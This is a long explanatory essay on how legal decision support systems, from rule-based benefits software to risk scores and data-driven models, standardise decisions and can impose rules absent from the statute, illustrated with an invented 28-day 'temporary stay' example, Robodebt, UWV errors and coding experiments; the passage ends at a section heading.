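# Controlling the rules that legal decision support systems impose

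## What are legal decision support systems, and in what sense do they regulate?

Legal decision support systems are computer programs that help a person apply legal rules to a case. Some guide an official through a list of questions and derive a conclusion from the answers. Others calculate an amount, find earlier judgments, produce a risk score or draft a text, and some now make decisions without a human operator. Tax offices, benefits agencies, prosecutors and courts use these programs. The official or judge who works with the system is its user. The person or company whose rights or duties the decision determines is the addressee, who usually doesn't see the system's screen.

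The programs exist to carry out the law, but they also change what people do in ways that the law does not require. An official who must fill in six screens in a fixed order handles a file differently from a colleague with a statute book and blank paper, and applicants and their advisers soon learn which documents they need for the screens. A system's regulating effect is this additional influence on users and addressees. It is looser than the effect of DVD region codes, which made it impossible to play a disc on another continent, because a decision support system works through the decisions that officials and judges make.

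### Four examples

Some early legal decision support systems applied benefits law. Tessec, from the 1980s, was an expert system, a program that imitates the reasoning of a human specialist. It covered the General Assistance Act, the Dutch law under which municipalities provided income support to people without other means. An official using a program of this kind enters the claimant's circumstances, and the program works out whether the claimant is entitled to benefit and how much they should receive. According to Svensson, a researcher at the University of Twente, several studies found that Tessec could improve decisions under the Act. Municipalities still did not adopt it, and its development stopped.

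A system that retrieves similar cases gives the user material but does not decide the answer. Van Noortwijk and De Mulder (2022), in *The Coming of Age of Legal Technology*, use the example of company directors' liability. In Dutch law, that liability depends on whether the director deserves a "serious reproach", and in 1997 the Supreme Court set out what can count as one. A lawyer looking for later cases can search for the 1997 judgment's reference number, but a plain text search will probably miss documents that contain the number only in their metadata, the descriptive fields attached to them. A system that has mapped the links between documents in advance will find these. Neither system prescribes an outcome, but in practice a busy judge will consider only the cases it lists.

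In parts of the United States, judges receive a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The Public Safety Assessment, one of the best-known instruments, uses facts such as the defendant's age and criminal record to estimate the chance that the defendant will fail to appear in court or reoffend. The judge does not have to follow the score.

A language model can draft the decision itself. An official could give a model the file of a permit application and the relevant statute, and ask for a reasoned refusal. The model composes the draft by predicting which words are likely to follow which, based on a very large body of text; nobody has written down the rules for it to apply. An official who corrects the draft starts from the model's selection of facts and arguments, which may differ from what the official would have selected alone. *Digitaal disciplineren anno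 2026* (Lokin, 2026), an inaugural lecture on legislation and digital government, treats it as an open question whether generative AI should be used to execute statutes at all. The main concern in the lecture is the principle of legality, under which public authorities need a basis in law for what they do.

### Written rules and learned patterns

In a rule-based system, people write the instructions. Timmer and Rietveld (2019), in *Rule-Based Systems for Decision Support and Decision-Making in Dutch Legal Practice*, describe the usual design, in which a knowledge base holds lawyers' expertise and a separate inference engine applies "if … then" logic to that knowledge and to the facts the user supplies. In a very simple example from Lokin, a statute reserves an allowance for adults, so the program compares the applicant's date of birth with the date of the application or another date the statute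 sets. A precise instruction like this, which represents a legal provision in the system, is a decision rule.

In the age check, the decision rule is the same as the provision, but many provisions are hard to match this way. Some contain an open term, such as "reasonable" or "temporary", whose application somebody has to work out case by case. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart wrote of the "open texture" of rules. Other provisions give the decision-maker discretion to weigh the circumstances of the case, often with the word "may". A programmer has to either replace the open term with something precise, so that the program can produce an answer, or let the program stop there and leave the question to the user.

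According to Timmer and Rietveld, the first expert systems could not fully reproduce the analysis of human lawyers and worked best with fairly simple rules and inputs, such as norms that allow only a yes or a no. They were also complex and expensive to maintain. By about 2000, most researchers had dropped the term "expert system" as too ambitious and spoke of decision support instead.

Data-driven systems learn from examples. Developers feed in large numbers of past cases, contracts or judgments, the software extracts patterns, and legal experts usually tell it during training which of its results were correct. Lokin describes how supervisory authorities use statistical techniques to turn records of past cases into a risk model, which then picks out the current files that deserve a check. People still choose the input data and the indicators, as Lokin points out, so these systems contain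 human decisions as well. However, a data-driven system has no identifiable line of code that corresponds to a given section of the act.

Rule-based systems can contain more than the law. Many of the selection rules that supervisors use are also hand-written, drawing on staff experience. According to Lokin, these rules are based on the agency's enforcement policy and not directly on the legislation. An addressee who faces an extra check because of such a rule won't find it in the statute.

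### From support to automation

Van Noortwijk and De Mulder sort legal software by how complex the processing is and how much the user influences the output. The examples above can be roughly ranked by user influence. The user has a large influence with a retrieval system, where they read the cases and draw the conclusion, and a smaller one with a calculator, where they supply facts and receive a result. Some systems have no user at all. Voermans describes how the system of the Centraal Justitieel Incassobureau, the Dutch agency that collects fines, imposes a penalty fully automatically once a speeding offence has come to light.

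*Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a survey of Dutch law and practice, cites exploratory research from 2018 in which 48% of the responding Dutch public authorities used algorithms. The share was highest among ministries (63%), followed by municipalities (50%). Many respondents stressed that a civil servant always reviews or investigates the outcome before a decision follows. Mainly agencies with very large numbers of cases, such as the Tax Administration and the service that pays student grants, use rule-based systems that decide without human involvement.

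AI in the narrower sense of self-learning software is growing from a small base. Three scans of Dutch public services found 74 applications in 2019, 165 in 2021 and 266 in 2024, many of them experiments. When the Netherlands Court of Audit asked authorities in 2024 to report their AI systems, they listed 433. Of these, 120 were in use, and most of those had no direct effect on citizens or businesses. At least in Dutch administration, therefore, most of the regulating effect still comes from the older, hand-written systems. Lokin notes that the large agencies use them to make many hundreds of thousands of decisions automatically, and that modern legislation has become too dense to carry out manually.

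Dutch law does not sharply distinguish between supporting a decision and automating it. Verboeket and van den Brink explain that the General Administrative Law Act defines a decision as a written decision by an administrative authority that contains a legal act under public law. This definition covers both decisions that a system informs and decisions that a system makes.

A human signature on the final decision is also a poor guide to who decided what, because that decision depends on a chain of smaller ones, such as which income counts, whether a condition is met, and which date applies. An official may sign every letter without having taken part in any of the steps that fixed the amount. Lokin deliberately includes these intermediate steps in the concept of digital execution because they determine the content and validity of the final decision.

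### Standardisation and rule-imposition

A legal decision support system can regulate in two ways that are easy to confuse. Standardisation makes decisions in similar cases more alike by fixing the questions, the data, the steps or the outcome. Rule-imposition enforces a rule that is absent from the legislation or narrower than it.

An invented statute illustrates the difference. It grants income support to residents and continues it during a "temporary" stay abroad. Officials have so far judged each stay by its length and reason, and they sometimes disagree about the same case. Suppose their municipality installs a program that requires them to record the length of the stay, the reason for it and the planned date of return, but leaves the judgement to them. Decisions will probably become more alike because all officials now weigh the same facts, but the program has not added anything to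 the meaning of "temporary".

The programs of the JURICAS project at Erasmus University Rotterdam questioned the user about all the criteria that seemed relevant to a case and then gave advice. More than a hundred lawyers used the system in their practice, according to a project publication that Timmer and Rietveld cite. *Knowledge Systems and Law* sets out an approach in which the program ensures that the user examines every criterion, and the user remains responsible for the decision.

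Decision support systems can also make decisions less alike. Suppose that officials in two neighbouring municipalities already agreed to accept stays of up to three months when a parent had fallen ill. Each municipality then buys a program from a different supplier. One program stops the payments after 28 days and the other after 60, although the statute contains neither limit. A claimant who spends six weeks with a sick mother now loses payments in the first municipality but not in the second. With a language model, the same thing could happen inside a single office if two drafts on identical facts differed and one of them applied a stricter test than the statute does.

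Standardisation and rule-imposition often occur together. A single national program with a 28-day limit would make all decisions alike and stricter than the law. The two effects still call for different arguments. Equal treatment is a legal principle, so an objection to standardisation has to show that the cases differed in a relevant way. An objection to rule-imposition concerns authority, because someone other than the legislator chose the 28-day limit. Such figures enter the software when legal text is translated into code.

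### Where the question comes from

The Netherlands was a likely place for this question to arise. Several Dutch universities had set up research groups in legal informatics during the 1980s, and by the early 1990s the government was running student grants and traffic fines largely by computer. Maaike Tragter and Anja Oskamp presented *Regulative Effects of Legal Decision Support Systems* (1995) in Maastricht at the annual conference of JURIX, the Dutch Foundation for Legal Knowledge Systems. JURIX's *Programme* (1995) lists the paper for 30 November.

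Two years later the same authors, Oskamp and Tragter, published a much longer article, *Automated Legal Decision Systems in Practice*, in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. Hage (1997), *Introduction. Papers from the Jurix '95 Conference*, opens the conference section of the same volume. The works that Oskamp and Tragter cite give an idea of the practice they had in mind, and include studies of student finance, the enforcement of traffic fines, the municipal population register, and COMPAS. This COMPAS is a computer system of the Dutch public prosecution service and shares only its name with the American risk score.

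Oskamp and Tragter argue that automated decision systems have considerable regulating effects because governments often use them to enforce legislation. In their view, the systems regulate the behaviour of users and addressees mainly through standardisation. This is plausible for the mass systems of the period, because a program that puts the same questions to every official and processes the answers in the same way produces uniform results. It is less obvious for a retrieval system, whose users may draw quite different conclusions from the same list of cases. Standardisation can also hide the rules a system imposes. If every claimant loses the benefit after 28 days, no odd decision stands out to make anyone ask where the limit came from.

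The article then classifies the systems to describe their regulating effects more clearly and to help developers avoid repeating the problems of the time. It attributes many of those problems to how the development process is organised, and divides that process by when developers build the system relative to the legislation it will enforce. Timing matters because a developer who begins after the statute has entered into force has a fixed text to work from, but must fill any gap alone, since parliament is no longer working on the bill. If development begins while the bill is still before parliament, the developer can report a gap in time for an amendment, but the text may change every month. One of the studies the article cites examines such tensions between lawmaking and system development under the Dutch student finance act.

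Oskamp and Tragter also found that existing procedures did not monitor the development process well. They recommend that legal procedures ensure the process yields a legally correct product. Developers should pay more attention to the legal status of the systems they build, and the legislator should take an active part in building them. An ex ante evaluation, made before a system goes into use, should identify possible regulating effects so that somebody can weigh the advantages against the drawbacks. They also write that the systems should be under effective control and that "transparency is indispensable."

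The list mixes remedies for two different problems. A procedure that guarantees a legally correct product addresses rule-imposition, because a 28-day limit with no basis in the statute is an error of law, however useful it is. Weighing pros and cons in advance suits standardisation, which can be lawful but unwelcome. Weighing an unauthorised rule against savings in staff time would wrongly imply that large enough savings could justify an error of law.

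Calling the regulating effects "considerable" is a judgement about their size, and evidence on that was slow to come. In 2000, Groothuis and Svensson were still asking in *Expert system support and juridical quality* whether expert systems improved decisions and guaranteed clients correct treatment. In *Justitia ex machina* (2024), a case study of an AI system and its impact on discretionary authority, Kolkman, Bex and colleagues write that the difficulties of adopting AI in government are only partly understood and that researchers rarely study them in practice.

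### Digital disciplining

Also in 2000, Stavros Zouridis published his dissertation *Digitale disciplinering* ("digital disciplining"), about the connections between legislation, computing and the organisation of government agencies. It examines two mass processes, the award of student grants and the administrative handling of traffic fines. Zouridis never explicitly defines the title phrase. Lokin, who returned to the book in her June 2026 lecture, takes it to mean how information technology orders and formalises government organisations and the legislation they carry out.

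Zouridis saw both benefits and a threat in this influence. Automation can help to realise legality, legal certainty and formal equality before the law, because a computer applies the rule to everyone every time. But it threatens the relative openness of legal rules, which leaves room to weigh interests in the individual case. Lokin describes the contrast using an old distinction in Dutch legal theory between deciding according to rules, which a machine can do, and legal reasoning, which involves finding the law when the rules do not settle a case.

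Oskamp and Tragter focus on users and addressees, while the dissertation adds an effect on lawmaking itself. Zouridis asked whether legislation still steers the administration or has gradually become a by-product of the interaction between agencies and their computers. If it has become a by-product, processes that elected bodies hardly influence would be disciplining the legislature without its noticing. The primacy of politics would have given way to what Zouridis, in a play on words, calls an "ultimate", with politics coming last. Lokin considers the problem more pressing now than in 2000 and warns that the legislature will end up in a supporting role unless it takes back control of digital execution, though who should have that control is disputed.

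Van Noortwijk and De Mulder expect power to shift in nearly the opposite direction. They compare software with the printing press, which let rulers instruct civil servants on a large scale and so made modern bureaucracy possible. When legislators can write rules that need little or no human intervention, they argue, the legislature's legal and political power will increase substantially, and administrators will gain power too. Both predictions can be right, but for different provisions. If parliament sets an age limit of eighteen, the computer applies that limit in every case and no official can soften it. But whoever writes the decision rule decides how many days "temporary" means when parliament uses that word without defining it.

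## How does a system come to impose rules that no legislator made?

A figure such as 28 days usually enters a program through routine work. Lawyers, analysts, programmers and form designers all help turn a statute into the program an official uses, and each makes choices that the statute leaves open. Lokin describes digital execution as a combination of algorithms and data in a particular order that leads to an outcome. A rule that no legislator made may therefore be a line of code, a missing data field or a step that comes too early.

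### From statute to screen

The provision in the invented income support statute that continues the benefit during a "temporary" stay abroad can illustrate all these tasks. In this example, a municipality commissions a program to apply the provision. The municipality, its staff and all the figures are also invented.

To interpret the law, the developers first ask a policy lawyer at the municipality what "temporary" means. The lawyer knows that officials rarely question a stay of up to four weeks, and replies by email that stays of that length are normally fine. The email has no legal status, but it is the only answer the developers have.

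A business analyst then writes the specification that the programmers will build from. Programmers cannot test for "normally", so the analyst writes that an absence is temporary if it lasts no more than 28 days. This changes the meaning of the lawyer's email, which described stays that raise no questions and so gave only a sufficient condition for calling a stay temporary. The specification makes the condition necessary as well, so every longer stay falls outside the statute. The supplier's contract requires a program that meets the specification, so the limit now binds the supplier, and the testers will check the program against the same document.

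Next, a database designer draws up the data model, the list of facts that the program can store. The rule needs only two dates, so the designer creates fields for departure and return and leaves out the reason for the stay. That seems sensible, since public bodies should not collect personal data they do not use. But nobody can then add a rule that depends on the reason without changing the database.

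Agencies often take their data from other organisations, which can bring in another statute's definitions. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes two Dutch systems, for child benefit and for income tax, that rely largely on such data. When agencies have no shared definition, they reuse data that mean approximately the same thing. The invented municipality might take the departure date from a population register that defines "left" for a different purpose.

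The programmer turns the specification into code. This programmer happens to be careful and remembers hearing about claimants who look after sick relatives. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding legislation*, explain a notation called defeasible logic, in which one rule can defeat another. In a simplified form of it, the programmer could write:

- r: abroad for more than 28 days ⇒ payment stops
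- s: abroad for more than 28 days and caring for a sick relative ⇒ payment does not stop
- s > r

The last line gives s priority when both rules apply. But a rule applies only when all its conditions hold, and the program has no field for establishing that a relative is sick. Rule s therefore never applies, and r settles every case. A lawyer who inspected the code would find the exception and might reasonably believe that it worked.

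The form designer builds the screen from the data model, with two date fields and no box for an explanation. The claimant concludes that the reason for the stay is irrelevant and does not mention it. The official who later opens the file cannot tell that anything is missing. In both systems that Zouridis and colleagues describe, the digital forms that citizens complete contain their own algorithms, so part of the decision takes place before the application reaches the agency.

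Some claimants leave the return date blank, so the program needs a default value. The programmer lets the stay continue until somebody enters a date. If a claimant comes home after three weeks but forgets to report it, they will lose the benefit on day 29.

Two years later, parliament amends the act so that a stay to care for a close relative always counts as temporary. The municipality has to pay for changes to the specification, the database, the code and the form, and the supplier schedules them for its next annual release. Until then the program still applies the old limit, which now clearly conflicts with the statute, so the maintenance manager who set the release date has in effect postponed the amendment.

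After many such changes, it may be hard to find out which rules a program applies. Zouridis and colleagues found that the decision rules in the child benefit and tax systems were virtually untraceable because both were old applications that had grown over the years. Even IT experts could not separate the rules from the rest of the administrative process. Past decisions were also hard to correct. When the agency withdrew a decision stored as a code, nobody could delete the code, so staff could only add a note that it was inaccurate.

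### What the limit does to a thousand claimants

Suppose that 1,000 claimants go abroad in the year before the amendment, 700 for up to 28 days and 300 for longer. Officials applying the statute would accept 690 of the short stays and refuse the other ten, because those claimants had moved abroad intending to stay and came back only when their plans failed. The officials would accept 180 of the longer stays, mostly because of illness in the family, and refuse 120.

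The program stops all 300 of the longer stays. It also stops 20 short stays because their return dates are blank, though officials would have accepted them.

| Length of stay | Claimants | Officials would continue payment | Program continues payment | Lose a payment that officials would have continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 28 days | 700 | 690 | 680 | 20 |
| More than 28 days | 300 | 180 | 0 | 180 |
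| Total | 1,000 | 870 | 680 | 200 |

Two hundred people lose a benefit that officials would have granted. The program also lets the ten who had moved away keep theirs, contrary to the statute. Comparing only the totals would show a difference of 190 and hide those ten errors.

Nobody decided that these 200 people should lose their benefit. The lawyer described ordinary holidays, and the analyst made the description testable. The database designer left out a field that no working rule used. The testers found that the program matched the specification, and the director approved it based on their report. Somebody chose the number 28, but no one with authority over the benefit considered whether a claimant who spends six weeks with a sick mother should go unpaid.

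In other cases people make the choice deliberately rather than through an honest misunderstanding. The Australian system known as Robodebt matched data automatically and raised debts against welfare recipients whom it flagged as overpaid. According to Witt and colleagues, the government raised hundreds of thousands of erroneous debts, and a class action ended in a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) cites an assessment that the developers could have used standards presented by lawyers and state officials but prioritized an efficient design that saved the government money.

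### Why a limit in code differs from a limit on paper

Officials worked with rough limits long before they had computers. An official whose office memo mentions four weeks can still read a letter about a sick mother and decide that six weeks is temporary. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, a chapter from the COHUBICOL research project on computational law, connects the difference to when interpretation happens. People applying a legal text have to interpret it in light of the circumstances. Self-executing code changes someone's position without anyone having to interpret anything before it runs. In the invented municipality, all the interpretation happened while the lawyer and the analyst were emailing each other, before anyone knew about the mother.

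Diver sees law as including both rules and opportunities to argue about what a rule ought to mean in a particular case. Diver uses "legality" for a system that preserves these opportunities. "Legalism" is the view that rules are commands that people simply have to obey. Code tends towards legalism if it gives people no opportunity to argue about what a rule ought to mean.

How far a system imposes rules of its own depends on how it is used. Diver places systems on a spectrum between legal normativity, where a text guides people who interpret it, and technological normativity, where the design of a device directs what people do. A database that displays the statute unchanged is close to the legal end, although its layout still influences how people read it. A benefits calculator can strongly affect claimants even if it has no power to decide their claims, because they may treat its answer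 as legally accurate even when it is wrong. Claimants who are wrongly shown "not entitled", for example, may never apply.

Diver accepts that legal texts are often obscure and expensive to access, and that digital technology can help with both problems. The argument is also weaker for provisions that leave little to interpret, such as an age limit, than for open terms, which legislators often choose because they cannot foresee every case.

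### Discretion moves to the designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives the best-known account of who gains this power. Bovens and Zouridis took the term "street-level bureaucrat" from the American political scientist Michael Lipsky, who used it for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion. Lipsky argued that these employees make policy through their daily decisions. Bovens and Zouridis argue that in large agencies this role has passed to system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts, who never see an individual case.

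Bovens and Zouridis trace this change in Dutch student grants over several decades. Officials originally estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes telephoned students to ask how they were doing. After the agency introduced computers in the mid-1960s, each automated step required the preceding steps to become more formal. A standard letter required standard categories of decision, which in turn required a fixed set of facts. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept or reject the computer's proposal. After a new act in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided alone. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. It becomes a system-level bureaucracy when applicants enter the data themselves and the remaining staff mainly develop and connect systems.

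Traffic enforcement changed more suddenly. Until 1990, a police officer, a prosecutor and a judge could each consider the circumstances of a speeding offence. A prosecutor could reduce the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a sign had been missing. Under the system introduced in 1990, cameras record the offence, a computer issues a fixed fine, and the law no longer permits that reduction.

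In these two histories, the systems imposed fewer rules of their own than it seems. Parliament wrote a detailed procedure for student finance and moved traffic offences into administrative law. Software made the stricter rules practical, and the wish to automate may well have encouraged them, but a fixed fine prescribed by law is a legislator's rule. The treatment of students' travel expenses is a clearer example of designers making a rule. The designers built their interpretation of the scheme into the student finance algorithm, and the administrative court did not accept it.

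Bovens and Zouridis write that computers have virtually perfected the implementation of the law, but also that designers constantly choose how to define vague terms. These claims are hard to reconcile. If a decision rule misstates the law, as the court found for travel expenses, a computer that applies the rule perfectly repeats the mistake in every case.

Rules that no legislator made existed before software. Officials at the student grants department sometimes awarded a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, a rule no legislature had made. Automation can remove prejudices of this kind. The newer problem is scale, because a mistaken decision rule affects everyone in the same position, not just the people whose files a single harsh official handles. Zouridis and colleagues report that computers made 77% of child benefit decisions in 2014, when the scheme had just under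 two million claimants, and decided about 90% of the 11 million income tax returns submitted each year.

Later research qualifies the idea that discretion simply moves. Zouridis and colleagues cite Jorna and Wagenaar, who found in 2007 that staff in system-level bureaucracies still had room for interpretation, but that the computer hid it. An official who knows which answer triggers a refusal can enter the facts differently. In the invented municipality, a sympathetic official might record a six-week stay as two three-week stays. The claimant would keep the benefit, and the 28-day limit would appear from the records to cause no difficulty.

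The formal hierarchy has not changed either. A minister or senior manager still has to approve each new application or connection. At the Dutch fine collection agency, a small group of software developers in a separate building periodically proposes improvements to management. The developers have no formal power to decide, but Zouridis and colleagues conclude that in practice they steer much of the development. Managers can choose only among the options they see, and they may never be asked to decide separately on an assumption inside a proposal.

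### Errors in two benefits systems

In the United States, Danielle Citron's article *Technological Due Process* (2008) made the Colorado Benefits Management System a standard example of wrongly coded law. The software required applicants for food assistance to answer whether they were "beggars". Escher and colleagues point out that this term did not appear in any legal text or supplementary administrative material. Such a question can discourage applicants even if the answer doesn't affect the calculation, so checking only the formulas would miss some of its effect. Escher and colleagues add that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to submit lower bids.

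The recent errors at UWV, the Dutch Employee Insurance Agency, have a different cause. UWV pays benefits under the WIA, an act for employees with a long-term incapacity for work, and the amount depends partly on the claimant's former daily wage. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Errors in WIA benefits, blind to signals, citizens affected* (2025) reports UWV's estimates that mistakes in daily wages between 2020 and 2024 led to at least 16,385 claimants receiving too little and at least 12,000 receiving too much. Those who received too little were underpaid by €2,745 gross on average over the whole period, and some by about €25,000.

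The evidence points mainly to human error that the software failed to catch. *Incapacity benefit warnings not picked up* (2025), the Court of Audit's interim findings, notes that staff receive no alert when they miscalculate a daily wage. Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication, reported that employees had to correct and interpret income data by hand, which left extra room for mistakes. According to *No response to hike in errors at Employee Insurance Agency* (2025), also from the Court of Audit, management and the ministry focused on eliminating waiting lists and disregarded whether payments were accurate. About a quarter of the reports by insurance doctors and employment counsellors could not be used to verify the assessments.

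The UWV case is therefore weak evidence that systems impose rules no legislator made, but it shows that omitting a check can cost as much as including a wrong rule. UWV planned to re-examine about 43,000 payments. It expected to pay out about €53 million extra and to spend about €58 million on making the corrections.

The case also gives a reason to distrust complaint figures. Complaints about WIA payments did not increase between 2020 and 2024, and the Court of Audit observed that the complicated calculation rules make it hard for clients to check their payments. A claimant who cannot recognise a calculation error is unlikely to recognise a decision rule that is narrower than the act. The 200 people in the invented municipality might be just as unlikely to complain, especially if their letter states the 28-day limit as though it came from the statute.

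### When several people code the same law

If the text of a law determined how to code it, competent people working separately would write equivalent programs. Researchers have tested this with speed limits, which look as precise as a rule can be. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes an experiment in which American researchers asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. A sensor in a car supplied its actual speed during a commute of about an hour. The limit was 55 miles per hour, according to Beyer's (2023) *Can We Harness AI?*, a profile of work at Boston University School of Law.

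Automation can create a gap in a legal provision that worked well without it. For example, a speed limit of 55 determines when a driver is speeding, but not how many offences the driver commits. In Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the researchers explain that the programmers had to choose between counting every reading above the limit as an offence and counting an unbroken series of them as one. If a sensor took a reading every second, ten minutes of speeding would count as 600 offences under the first approach and one under the second. Police officers with speed guns never had to make this choice because they had no continuous record.

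Witt and colleagues gave sections of the Australian Copyright Act to three legally trained research assistants who had already worked together on coding legislation. In the first week, the assistants had up to seven and a half hours to independently encode four exceptions to copyright infringement, including use for research or study. At the start of the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms and then separately encoded three other sections. Witt and colleagues calculated the similarity between two coders by dividing the number of items the two shared by the average number each had produced. For example, two coders with fifty terms each and five in common would score 10%.

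| Average similarity between coders | First week | Second week, after agreeing on terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Terms after the researchers tidied the files | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules after the researchers tidied the files | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The zero overstates the disagreement, because a program compared the text of the encodings, and different texts can lead to the same result. For example, one coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule, while another writes separate rules for A and B. Much of the apparent disagreement disappeared when the researchers tidied up names and tenses.

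Other differences were more substantial. One participant used a single term for "research or study", while another divided the same passage into at least eight terms, separating lecturing from teaching and research from study. A later programmer could attach an exception to teaching in the second version but not in the first. Witt and colleagues also warn that restructuring a rule to suit the programming language can accidentally change its legal meaning.

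The experiment had three participants and used different sections each week, so it cannot establish how much coders generally disagree. It suggests that agreeing on vocabulary, one possible control at the design stage, makes coders' terms more alike but has much less effect on their rules. A stricter test would run the same cases through each encoding and compare the answers.

Escher and colleagues came closer to this by asking fifteen teams to build an online tool from an excerpt of the United States Bankruptcy Code, then testing the tools with hypothetical debtors. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts for fraud, child support and student loans. A court can still release a debtor from student loans if repayment would cause "undue hardship".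 Courts agree that every debt has to be assessed separately.

Only two of the fifteen tools advised correctly and completely on the three kinds of debt. One came from the nine teams of computer scientists and one from the six mixed teams. Some teams thought a fraudster could escape a debt by enrolling in school, and built this into the tool. Others assumed that anyone who had ever paid child support could not file for bankruptcy. In the mixed teams, several law students explained the provision correctly, but the outlines and flowcharts they drew for their partners left out what should happen to a debtor with more than one kind of debt. The computer scientists treated these documents as authoritative, much as the programmers in the invented municipality treated the specification. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

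Of the nine computer science teams, six repeated the phrase "undue hardship" and left the user to interpret it, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one omitted the exception, so no student debtor could qualify. All six mixed teams recognised that the term was ambiguous. One told users to consult a lawyer, and the other five replaced the term with something stricter than the courts require, because they wanted categories that a computer could apply. Many of the law students substituted the federal poverty line for a "minimal" standard of living, although courts have released debtors who were not in poverty. One tool asked whether the user would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities.

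Legal knowledge therefore did not prevent people from imposing rules here, and in one respect it encouraged them to. The law students saw that "undue hardship" was open to interpretation and gave it a fixed meaning, whereas most of the computer scientists copied the term without noticing that it was open. Copying leaves a debtor without legal training to guess what the term means, but it does not add a rule to the statute.

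The experiment included only six mixed teams, too few to show that lawyers make no difference. The participants were mostly students who finished within a few hours, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long experience. No team let users answer in their own words, but the researchers had supplied starter files with a page for survey questions, which may have suggested fixed answers. Professional developers also work from templates, which could influence them in the same way.

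Confidence in the tools was a poor guide to their quality. Fifteen of the nineteen computer scientists would have allowed court clerks to record the tool's output as the official outcome of a case, but none of the six law students would have. The computer scientists had spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law online, compared with thirty-one for the law students. Burdon (2024) distinguishes computational, legal and regulatory approaches to interpreting a text for coding, each with its own rationale. Someone who thinks only computationally will look for bugs, and may miss a wrong legal limit in a program that otherwise runs correctly.

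### Rules that come from data

A data-driven system can impose a limit that nobody wrote down, even as a working assumption. It learns from examples labelled with the answers it should reproduce. If those labels come from past decisions, whatever determined the decisions becomes part of the pattern the system learns, whether it was the statute, an office habit or an old program.

Suppose that the invented municipality replaces its program with a model trained on the 1,000 earlier cases. The developers label a stay "not temporary" if payment stopped. The old program stopped payment in 320 cases, but officials applying the statute would have continued it in 200 of them, so 62.5% of the "not temporary" labels are wrong. The length of the stay predicts the label very well, and a model that reproduced all the labels would still apply the old program's 28-day limit to these cases. It would score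 100% in a test on these records but give the wrong answer for 210 people, including the ten whose payments should have stopped.

Many models produce a score, and somebody also has to set the threshold above which a file goes to an investigator. A manager whose staff can examine fifty files a month may set it so that about fifty files exceed it. If two investigators leave, the manager raises the threshold. A claimant who would have faced a check in March would not face one in April, though neither the claimant's circumstances nor the law has changed.

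Such a threshold becomes a rule when the municipality automatically suspends payments above a certain score, or when investigators treat a high score as proof. It does not decide anybody's rights as long as an investigator examines the file with an open mind. The threshold also affects later training, because investigators rarely check files below it. The records therefore contain few discovered errors in those files, and a model trained on them will rate such files as safe.

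Zouridis and colleagues report that Dutch agencies give data analysts considerable freedom. The tax administration uses analysis to look for fraud and to create "green lanes" for taxpayers whose profiles suggest little risk. Management has to approve a new application, but a manager reviewing a proposed threshold will probably see how many files it selects and how many errors it is likely to find. Neither figure would show that the model had learned to treat 28 days as the end of a temporary stay.

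## How far do the systems standardise decisions, and when is that unwanted?

The main argument for standardising decisions is that two claimants in the same position should get the same answer, whichever official handles the file. Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors*, list consistency among the principles of the rule of law because it keeps individual judges' biases out of their decisions and makes the law predictable. For example, a claimant who wants to visit a sick mother abroad needs to know before leaving whether the benefit will continue. Valvoda and colleagues do not treat consistency as absolute, since the law sometimes has to develop to meet new needs.

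Judges at the French courts of appeal in Douai and Rennes spent three months testing a program designed to reduce variation in their rulings, according to McBride in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*.

### How much human decisions vary

Bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, can depend a lot on which magistrate hears the case. Magistrates there decide whether a defendant can go home on a personal bond or must first pay cash bail. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 magistrates, starting from 22,361 cases. The study matched each case with similar ones, giving extra weight to factors such as the type of offence and the defendant's age. The same magistrate reached the same outcome in two similar cases about 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for two different magistrates.

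Magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases. Two magistrates who each refused that share of defendants at random would agree about 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). Manchanda and colleagues call 55% agreement close to random guessing, but it is lower than this 71%, which suggests that some magistrates release far more people than others.

Most of the magistrates followed a stable pattern of their own. The researchers fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age and earlier warrants, to each magistrate's rulings. With at most five questions in a row, the trees reproduced at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Age mattered for all of them, but the other important factors differed. For one pair of magistrates, the models gave opposite answers for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger.

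The 85% excludes about 18% of the cases, which Manchanda and colleagues removed before fitting these trees because no good simple model predicted their outcome. They read 100 of these and traced every one to a mistake on a form, to events outside the county that the data did not cover, or to details that came up at the hearing. Two of the removed cases concerned assault on a family member and looked alike in the data, but the violence was much worse in one, and the magistrate refused that defendant a personal bond. The researchers treat such cases as noise, which makes sense when the aim is to model a magistrate's usual behaviour, but the missing detail decided the outcome for these two defendants.

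Researchers have also looked for influences on decisions that have nothing to do with the case. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a finding that judges in Louisiana gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Researchers dispute some findings of this type, including a well-known one about parole decisions, which critics argue overlooked other factors.

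Comparing whole court systems is harder because no two courts hear the same cases. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a measure that addresses this problem, called the Legal Inconsistency Coefficient. Researchers train a separate model, or "virtual judge", on each region's judgments, give all the models the same cases and calculate how much their predictions differ. They have applied it to a large set of Chinese criminal cases. A ministry could use the same method before and after introducing a decision support system, although some of the disagreement would come from the models' errors.

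### The same number of errors, but different people

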